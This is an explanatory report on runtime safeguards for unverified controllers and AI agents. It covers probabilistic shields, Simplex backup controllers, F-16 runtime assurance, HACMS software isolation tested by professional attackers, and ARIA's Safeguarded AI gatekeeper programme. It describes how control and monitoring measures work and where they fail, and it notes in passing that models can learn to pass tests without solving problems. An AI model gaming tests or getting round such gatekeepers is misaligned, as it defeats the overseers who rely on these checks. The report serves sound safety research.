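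The pessimistic shield keeps full safety but is less permissive. It calculates risk as if the agent will do the most dangerous thing possible wherever its behaviour is unknown, so the agent must act safely before it can take a risk. In the three-stage process, the worst possible risk is 27.1%, and the agent must first lower it by 7.1 percentage points. A harmless action at the first stage lowers it by 8.1 points, and the shield then allows the risky action at the second stage. If the agent instead chooses by coin toss at the first stage, the worst possible risk falls by only 4.05 points, so the shield substitutes the harmless action. The optimistic shield would allow the coin toss. In the example with L and R, the pessimistic shield blocks the harmful action in both states, although it could safely allow it in one of them.

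A saturated shield is fully safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. For L and R, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only in L and another allows it only in R. Others split the risk, for example by letting the agent choose the harmful action with a probability of up to 0.3 in L and 0.7 in R. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every environment and every limit that some policy can meet, but they have no general algorithm that computes one. There are usually many saturated shields and no mathematical reason to prefer one, so somebody has to decide which safe behaviour is worth keeping.

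### Building a shield from records

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices, each with the history that led to it, and tentatively add each choice to what the shield allows. After each addition, a program calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach under the enlarged shield, and removes the choice if that risk exceeds the limit. Every shield in the sequence is therefore safe.

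The program accepts whichever harmful action comes first in the log, the one in L or the one in R, and must then reject the other. Choices of little value can therefore use up the allowed risk that better ones later in the log would have needed.

The online version needs no log at the start. During the first run, the agent can take only the safest actions, but the program records every action the agent proposes. Between runs, the program adds as many of these proposals to the allowed actions as the limit permits. The shield may therefore block a safe but risky-looking action in the first run and allow it in the next, and it blocks less as experience accumulates.

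Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield immediately, to spare the agent the first refusal, would break the guarantee. If a run reached L, the program would test the harmful action there, calculate a total risk of only 0.5 and allow it. If the run reached R instead, the program would start from the same shield and allow the harmful action there too. The agent would cause harm whichever state it reached, even though each updated shield is safe by itself.

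If a model already in use has fixed behaviour that is within the risk limit, a shield built this way from a complete log of its unshielded runs would never interfere with it, because the risks of its choices can never add up to more than its overall risk. But if the organisation replaces a model that took its risks in L with one that takes equally acceptable risks in R, the old shield will block the new model. The organisation would then have to rebuild the shield from the new model's behaviour.

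### How much the shields blocked

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on two drone deliveries, a slippery corridor with a pit, and a power-management problem in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. They tried three agents on each: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. The table gives the share of the agent's choices that each of four shields allowed in some of these tests. The offline shield was built from a log of a million steps.

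| Agent and task | Risk limit | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Greedy, corridor | 20% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Greedy, power management | 5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | About 100%, over the limit | 83.9% | 84.8% |
| Greedy, smaller drone task | 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | About 100%, over the limit | 53.8% | 65.6% |
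| Timid, smaller drone task | 5% | 1.4% | 55.4% | 72.8% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Greedy, larger drone task | 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

The new shields usually allowed much more than a classical shield while keeping to the limit. The additive δ-shield, which offers no guarantee, was unpredictable and often behaved either like a classical shield or as if there were no shield. In the power-management task, it left the greedy agent's risk at 47.9% against a limit of 5%. In the larger drone task, however, it kept the risk to 13.9% and allowed more than either of the new shields.

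The timid drone agent stayed within its limit without any shield, yet the offline shield blocked about one in seven of its choices. Under the theorem, this blocking is not inevitable for a single agent with fixed behaviour. The more likely cause is that even a million steps did not cover every history the agent could produce.

The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one. The optimistic shield blocked little and often failed badly. With a limit of 1%, the random agent in the larger drone task still crashed in about 78% of runs. Heck and colleagues also tried a version of the offline shield that ignores the history and uses only the current state. It allowed far less in the corridor and for the greedy drones, but it sometimes allowed more in power management, because what it learned about a state applied to every route leading there.

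The extra computation was modest. On a single processor core, a classical shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 choices a second, including simulation time. The offline shield handled 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. Memory use stayed below 500 megabytes. In most cases the offline shield was close to its best after 40,000 steps. The online shield slows down as runs get longer, but even with 200 steps per run it took less than 4 milliseconds per choice. The largest of these environments had about 87,000 states, and the program had the exact transition probabilities for all of them.

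### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem does not apply to classical shields, because their limit is zero. It also rules out a perfect shield only in some environments. For instance, if no policy in an environment can exceed the limit, a shield that blocks nothing is both safe and maximally permissive.

A more useful exception arises when the agent supplies the missing information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) requires the agent to give, along with each action, a safety level for every state that might come next, which is the highest risk it may run from that state onwards. The shield checks that the average of these levels, weighted by the probability of each state, does not exceed the current level, and that no level is below the lowest risk attainable from its state.

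In the example with L and R, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. It can declare a level of 1 for L and 0 for R, which averages 0.5 and lets it take the harmful action in L but not in R. It can also declare the reverse, but it cannot declare 1 for both, because the average would be 1. By declaring suitable levels, the agent can therefore follow any of the three safe policies in the table, but not the unsafe one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained under this shield meets the limit, and that the best of them earns as much reward as the best safe policy without the shield, provided the program knows the lowest attainable risks exactly.

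This held in simulations with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety. The shielded agent stayed within the limit during training and afterwards. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly when it had to cross a bridge over lava, where the most direct route was too dangerous.

The robust shield from the previous section, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built later for uncertain environments, works the same way but requires the average to stay within the budget even under the worst transition probabilities in its ranges. *ProSh* (2025) attaches a similar budget to each state without needing a model of the environment in advance. It limits the expected total penalty for violations, with later violations counting for less. Its consistency conditions hold only approximately.

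All three methods require an agent that can declare budgets, and a model already in use generally cannot. The payments agent from the first section produces tool calls, but not a risk allowance for each thing that might happen next. The company could retrain it to produce both, but that would change the model. It could instead add a separate program that declares budgets for the model. Unless that program knew what the model would do in situations that have not arisen, it would have to guess where the model would need a risk allowance, and a wrong guess would block safe behaviour as an ordinary shield does.

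## How do backup controllers and isolation make unverified parts usable?

When a gatekeeper refuses a payment, the money stays in the account and the company can usually sort the matter out later. But when a checker refuses an aircraft's steering command, something still has to fly the aircraft. Engineers therefore often pair the unverified system with a backup controller, a simple and trusted system that takes over after a refusal.

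### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The architecture combines an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch that chooses between them.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting problem. A programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct and also has a much faster one that is too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program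 does.

Steering is harder to check than sorting because it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's switch therefore rejects only commands that might take the machine beyond the point where the simple controller could stabilise it. This is a weaker test, since a bad command can pass as long as the simple controller can still repair its effects.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The old system works as a backup because engineers understood it well. An organisation that depends on an old language model can't use it as the backup for a newer one, since nobody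 has verified the old model either.

Like Anderson's reference monitor, the simple controller and the switch must be safe from tampering. The unverified part must also be unable to stop them from running on time.

### Recoverable states

The switch has to act while the backup controller can still recover. For a car, the braking distance determines when that is. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

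Suppose this car is 50 metres from a wall and the switch makes a decision once a second. The advanced controller might propose one of two commands:

- If the car holds its speed, it will be 30 metres from the wall a second later and will need 25 metres to stop. The switch allows this.
- If the car speeds up by 2 metres per second, it will be 29 metres from the wall, doing 22 metres a second, and will need 30.25 metres to stop. The switch refuses and brakes.

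After the car has travelled for one second at constant speed, another second at that speed would leave it 10 metres from the wall, so the switch now has to brake. The car stops 5 metres from the wall.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car approaching a wall to distinguish states that satisfy the safety rule now from states in which the system can go on satisfying it. At 29 metres from the wall and 22 metres a second, the car has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The winning region of the water-tank game made the same distinction, but it accounted for everything a controller could do, whereas a Simplex switch usually accounts only for what one particular backup controller can do.

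A better backup therefore gives the advanced controller more freedom. With brakes half as strong, the car would need all 50 metres to stop, and the switch would have to trigger the brakes at once. If the engineers assumed strong brakes and the car had weak ones, the switch would trigger the brakes too late and the car would hit the wall.

### Black-box Simplex

For a complicated machine, it can be very difficult to prove that a backup controller is safe and to work out in advance where it can recover. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, move this work to run time, so that neither controller needs a proof. At each step:

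1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds a plan for reaching safety after that command.
3. A trusted decision module simulates the command and the plan. It accepts them only if every state along the way is acceptable and the machine can remain safe indefinitely at the end, as a parked car can.
4. If the module accepts, the machine carries out the command and the module stores the rest of the plan. If the module rejects the proposal or runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command in the plan already stored.

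For the car at 50 metres, the proposal might be "hold speed for one second, then brake to a stop". The simulation covers about three and a half seconds and ends with the car stopped. If the backup controller produces nonsense a second later, the module still holds the instruction to brake.

The safety proof is another induction. The module starts with a safe plan. After each command, the rest of the plan is still safe, and the module replaces a plan only with another that it has checked. It therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers do. But the trusted base now includes the decision module and its model of the machine. If wind or sensor error matters, the module must check every state the machine might reach, not just a single simulated path.

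A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control under three conditions: all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

A test of black-box Simplex used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The advanced controller ignored the other aircraft, and the backup consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex, set to keep aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the closest approach under black-box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

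Black-box Simplex can also interfere less. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart. Under black-box Simplex, the aircraft flew much straighter routes and came within 1,600 feet of each other.

Critics of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, objected that nobody could write a complete definition of safety or prove anything useful about the distant future. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers black-box Simplex as part of the answer. The gatekeeper only has to establish, over a horizon as short as two steps, that the backup controller can still recover, so it need not establish that the advanced controller will always behave well.

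This makes the specification much smaller. The car's decision module needs only a rule against collisions and grounds for assuming that a stationary car is safe, not a full definition of good driving. The rule and the assumption can still be wrong. For example, a car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger even though it followed its plan.

### Backup controllers in flight

Engineers call this family of methods runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when an American student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

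In this case, the unverified controller is the pilot. Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety margin, would meet the ground. The F-16 version uses only one manoeuvre, which engineers could check in advance and pilots already knew from training.

The Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop Auto GCAS, and the lab's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, the cause of three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. According to the U.S. Air Force, testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent trials, the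 failure rate could still be about 0.2% per recovery. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for such tests to establish.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which leaves some crashes possible. Pilots can also switch it off, and it then can't prevent any crashes. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. To find out when a recovery would feel premature, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. The designers then set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

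Newer designs reduce the pilot's control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew one called Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It sends the aircraft the command

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

where λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre can recover. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The aircraft passed all 14 tests, which included limits on altitude, position and acceleration, and in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

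The measured acceleration still exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*. Guardrails had kept its own commands within the limit, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model predicted. Singletary and colleagues suggest a wider margin or a better model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because the designers had chosen to leave the pilot some control there. All these tests used a human pilot, although the method is also meant for AI.

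The standards body ASTM has an aviation standard for runtime assurance, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. It also covers off-the-shelf products whose makers did not follow traditional aerospace processes, which would describe most existing AI models. One advantage, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes, though they still need some confidence in that controller.

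### Isolating old software in HACMS

A backup controller is of little use if an attacker can reach it through the unverified software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, worked on this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's work on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

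DARPA first gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, fly it themselves and crash the operator's computer.

In the first phase, the researchers rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software. They moved it to a more powerful processor, gave it a new operating system, and rewrote the flight control and much of the communication code in a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. After another six weeks, the attackers had not found a way in. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code but lacked some of the original's functions, including about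 a fifth of its satellite navigation.

Rebuilding everything is seldom possible, so in the second phase the researchers included unverified software. They chose a vision application running on Linux, with access to the camera and wireless hardware, to represent the older components in real vehicles. They ran it on the quadcopter's mission computer alongside the verified code that communicated with the ground. They separated the two with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). Boeing's researchers set up the helicopter's software in a similar way.

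seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers spent eleven person-years proving that the code meets its specification. It comes much closer to Anderson's demand for a security mechanism small enough to check than GCOS III did. The developers also proved that it can keep programs in separate partitions from interfering with one another.

This time DARPA let the attackers start inside the vehicle, with root access to the Linux partition, so they could run any program there with full privileges. After six weeks they still could not get out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle's operation. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the vision application, but every function needed for flight kept working. In the helicopter's flight test, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

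Fisher and colleagues call this a "cyber-retrofit" and compare it to protecting a building from earthquakes by raising it, rebuilding its foundations and reattaching it. The work was extensive. The researchers left the vision application alone but replaced the software beneath it and the critical code beside it. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. The results also depend on the attackers having no physical access and the hardware being correct, both of which were assumed.

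Isolation protects the rest of the vehicle from a bad component, but it doesn't make that component's output correct. In the third phase, the researchers therefore added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

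### Actions that cannot be undone

Vehicles suit these methods unusually well. Engineers know the equations of flight, and Singletary and colleagues needed only eight of them for their model. An aircraft in difficulty can also return to level flight or circle until someone intervenes. Mehmood and colleagues require both a known model and a safe fallback for black-box Simplex. Someone must be able to construct a safe plan, and the decision module must be able to use the model to prove that the plan is safe.

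If an AI agent emails a customer file to the wrong person, it can ask the recipient to delete the file, but no later command can guarantee that the recipient hasn't read or copied it. A Simplex switch can allow a doubtful steering command because the backup controller can correct it afterwards. An email gatekeeper can't rely on later correction, so it has to check whether a message is acceptable before sending it. That check requires the detailed definition of harm that Simplex was meant to make unnecessary.

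*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a similar limit. It recommends the wider approach for electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it.

Many office actions are easier to reverse than sending an email. Tether, for example, can discard a coding agent's changes to files. Refusing an action is also often a safe fallback, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have. But refusing isn't always safe, because some payments, like the four payouts in the first section, have deadlines.

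A company can also make some actions recoverable by delaying them, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or payments until the evening. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Engineers can calculate the car's stopping distance from its speed and brakes, but they have no comparable formula for how long a clerk needs to spot a misdirected payment.

Isolation carries over to AI agents more easily than backup controllers do, because it needs no recovery manoeuvre. A company can run its payments agent in a partition without the bank's credentials, so that every payment has to go through the gatekeeper. But the accounts department uses the agent for the payments it proposes, whereas the helicopter could fly without its vision application. The company therefore has to let those proposals out of the partition and needs a rule for judging them, like the line on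 a map used to judge the helicopter's position.

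## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme plan, and why did it change course?

The geofence on the HACMS helicopter only had to compare the aircraft's position with a line on a map. A gatekeeper for an electricity grid needs a more complex rule, because a command that looks harmless now may cause a blackout later if demand rises, the wind drops or a generator fails. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 to build gatekeepers for such systems. Within two years it had cancelled the machine-learning work that the gatekeeper depended on and turned to proving that security software is correct.

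### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The programme applied the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. David Dalrymple, the first author, was also the programme's first director. In this framework, an AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model has to cover every future effect of the system's actions that matters for safety and, where possible, allow for more than can really happen, as the abstraction of the water tank did.
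- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally with risk limits that come from collective deliberation.
- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest cases it produces a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a simple program can check.

The world model gives probabilities where there is enough evidence. Otherwise, it gives a range of possibilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using ranges for human behaviour because they doubt that a model of people can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

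### Checking a command to the grid

Suppose an AI system helps balance a small electricity grid. Five identical gas units together produce 800 megawatts, wind farms supply the rest, and a battery can add up to 130 megawatts for half an hour. The AI forecasts stronger wind and proposes cutting the gas units' total output to 750 megawatts to save fuel.

The world model covers the next half hour. It gives a range of 980 to 1,020 megawatts for demand and 280 to 340 megawatts for wind power, but assigns no probabilities within those ranges. It gives each gas unit at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The specification requires the probability of a power shortage to be at most one in a million.

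The verifier has to assume the worst value in each range, which means 1,020 megawatts of demand and 280 megawatts of wind. If no unit fails, the grid has 280 + 750 = 1,030 megawatts, which is enough even without the battery. If one of the five units fails, the grid has 280 + 600 megawatts plus 130 from the battery, for a total of 1,010, which is 10 too few. The chance of at least one failure can be as high as about 1 in 2,000, far above the limit, so the gatekeeper refuses the command.

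The AI then proposes 770 megawatts. Each of the five units would produce 154 megawatts, so if one failed, the grid would still have 280 + 616 + 130 = 1,026 megawatts, which is enough. A shortage would require at least two failures. There are ten possible pairs of units, and the chance that both units in a given pair fail is at most 1 in 100 million, so the chance of a shortage is at most 1 in 10 million. The gatekeeper therefore allows the command.

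The certificate consists of these sums, which anyone can check without knowing how the AI arrived at 770. A trial run would have been a poor substitute. Even if every unit failed as often as the model allows, a week at 750 megawatts would have about an 85% chance of passing without a failure, so the first command would probably have looked safe.

Like the water tank's guarantee, this one holds only if the world model is right. If all five units draw gas from the same pipeline, one fault could stop them all at once, and the figure of 1 in 10 million would not hold.

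*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, gives an example of a subtler specification, which limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. On this grid, two failures would cause a shortage even if the gas units stayed at 800 megawatts, so such a rule would not count that shortage against the AI. But the shortage would be 18 megawatts larger with the units at 770, and a rule based only on whether a shortage occurs would miss the difference.

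Five gas units are few enough to check by hand, but a national grid has so many components that finding a proof could be extremely difficult. Dalrymple wanted AI to do this work. The search can be as complicated as necessary, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code.

### Levels of guarantee

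Not every verifier produces a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests the system, first ad hoc, then with a standard set of tests, then with randomly varied ones |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail, at level 5 with access to its internal states |
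| 6–7 | Uses a method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A level 7 method's estimate eventually approaches the true risk, but if the method stops after an hour, nobody knows how far off the estimate is.

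The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and at level 1 the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 2 uses machine-learned models of cause and effect that people can test against known science, and at level 3 experts have audited the whole model. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The payment counter from the first section is an example, since its limit holds whatever happens outside the checker, as long as the computer runs the code correctly.

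The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Levels near the bottom use the impressions of human judges and rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets. Level 3 covers hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the shortage limit for the grid. Higher levels combine formal logic with neural networks that recognise human concepts, or cover safety more comprehensively. A level 7 specification would contain everything people might want in every context.

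A high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. A level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 world model shows only that the AI behaves well inside the simulator.

ARIA's programme aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verification at levels 7 to 9. Dalrymple originally looked only for proved bounds, but later widened the plan to include estimates that become correct in the long run, provided that the program also searches for the worst cases. The programme could therefore have met its goals with a weaker guarantee than the paper requires for high confidence.

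### The original plan

Dalrymple used "gatekeeper" to mean a whole way of preparing and deploying AI, not just a checker at the action boundary. This approach had three AI components, all adapted from existing frontier models. The first would help experts write the world model and the specification, the second would search for proofs, and the third would turn a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

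This third component matters for an organisation that already depends on a model, because ARIA planned to retrain a copy of a frontier model for one task rather than only put a checker around the existing model. The organisation would have had to switch to the new version. Dalrymple also included a second route, closer to a shield, in which a fast verifier checks decisions while the system runs and a backup policy takes over when a check fails. He expected this to help where proving every case in advance would take too much computation.

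The programme had three technical areas. Dalrymple aimed each at a claim that sceptics might make:

| Area | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation and has a proved risk limit |
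| Applications | Nobody would use such a system, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that runs one in its actual operations |

The scaffolding consisted of mathematical theory, software, user interfaces and research on how groups should decide which risks are acceptable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory work lists 22 projects, which together were meant to define languages for world models, specifications, neural networks and proof certificates.

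ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation a grant of £18 million for machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a first phase in which up to five teams had three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The winner would need strong security and a governing board that put humanity's interests first when deciding what to publish. Dalrymple saw a risk in the technology itself, because an AI that reliably meets any specification will also meet one that ignores some of the people it affects.

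For applications, he looked for problems that scientists already understand but that have too many interacting parts for existing methods. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, designing clinical trials and allocating capacity in mobile phone networks. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

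According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the applications were also meant to demonstrate a way of providing AI to customers with far less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. A customer can ask a model for almost anything through a chat interface, whereas a gatekeeper would give a grid operator only grid commands that had passed a check against that grid's specification.

Dalrymple hoped that this demonstration would help countries and companies agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He modelled their choice as a game with two variables, the years of research the safer route needs and the share of unrestricted AI's profit it can earn meanwhile. He put the prevailing view at 30 years and 3%, and under those values no player would want an agreement. He hoped that a successful programme would change that view to 13 years and 6%, which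 would give each player reason to join if the others did. Even a gatekeeper that worked perfectly would therefore not bring about the agreement if it arrived too late or if nobody wanted to join.

### What the first application teams produced

Nine research teams across the UK joined the first phase of the applications work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple had designed this as a preparatory phase in which the teams would find out what each industry needed and draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's own tools were ready.

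One of the teams, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains and is led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test products.

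The interviews indicate where companies might want a gatekeeper, and the models could become part of one. Neither measures how many bad decisions a gatekeeper would stop in a real supply chain, or how many good ones it would block. ARIA had left those measurements to a second phase with fewer, larger teams.

### Cancelling the machine-learning grant

The first change was that ARIA abandoned the selection for the £18 million grant. It had set 1 October 2025 as the deadline for proposals. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November.

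Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations, and he was responding to a trend over the last four or five models. He now expected that many of the capabilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would appear soon anyway. With the deadline close, he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

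ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding, which it now calls tooling. Dalrymple wanted to extend the tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand professional attackers, and Kathleen Fisher, who had led that programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

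He also expected the tools to improve the models. ARIA would release the tools as open source, and AI companies could use them to train models to write programs together with proofs. A model can learn to pass a fixed set of tests without solving the underlying problem, but a proof checker is harder to cheat because the proof has to cover every case.

Later events support part of this forecast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. However, Dalrymple had also expected the cancelled organisation to work on modelling power grids and supply chains well enough to support a guarantee, which is a different task from verifying software.

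### Dropping the physical applications

Early in 2026, ARIA cancelled the planned second call for applications that combine software with physical systems. The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA again cited the speed of AI progress, and added more specifically that this progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve harmful or beneficial purposes, such as finding software weaknesses for an attacker or a defender. ARIA was comparing its gatekeeper with the general chat interface, so "openly available" probably includes models that anyone can use over the internet as well as those that anyone can download.

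ARIA doesn't explain the connection, but it is fairly easy to infer. If developers had judged their most powerful models too dangerous for general release, a gatekeeper might have been the only acceptable way to offer them to a grid operator or a drug company. Those customers would have had a strong reason to accept its costs and restrictions. Instead, the models became available through ordinary interfaces, so customers didn't need a gatekeeper to get access. Attackers could use the models too, which made better defences urgent.

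### A new director and a new thesis

Dalrymple then decided to become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. She co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and had been the programme's technical specialist since before its launch. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026), Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and because "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". ARIA would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

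The second reason ended the original plan's larger purpose, which for Dalrymple was to make an agreement attractive by showing that guarantees were feasible and profitable. Once an agreement in time looked unlikely, the same money could do more good in projects that help even if nobody else takes part. A verified firewall, for example, protects the power station behind it whether or not other countries put their AI models behind gatekeepers.

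The new thesis has only two technical areas, tooling and applications. The applications start with cybersecurity and may later return to energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems. Dalrymple had given two reasons for starting with cybersecurity in the November interview. The first was that feedback arrives faster in information technology, which matters if AI changes society sooner than expected. The second was that the same tools could help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves.

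### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA (2026) argued in its call for proposals that reducing the openings for attack in software would let defenders concentrate their limited resources and make attacks more expensive. It asked for software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, with AI doing much of the work. As in HACMS, professional attackers would try to break the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing put the award for this team at £2 million to £3 million.

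SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the projects run in eight-week sprints so that teams can raise their ambitions as AI improves. ARIA had offered £20 million and eventually committed £22 million to eight projects. It also opened a rolling call for a few more teams, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to *ARIA*, a later listing by Innovate UK Business Connect.

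The eight projects' targets range from code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. Of these targets, containment is closest to gatekeeping, and it resembles the isolation of the vision application on the HACMS quadcopter.

### Timing, adoption and feasibility

ARIA's reasons for changing course were about when gatekeepers would be ready and who would want them. The agency did not report building a gatekeeper and seeing it fail.

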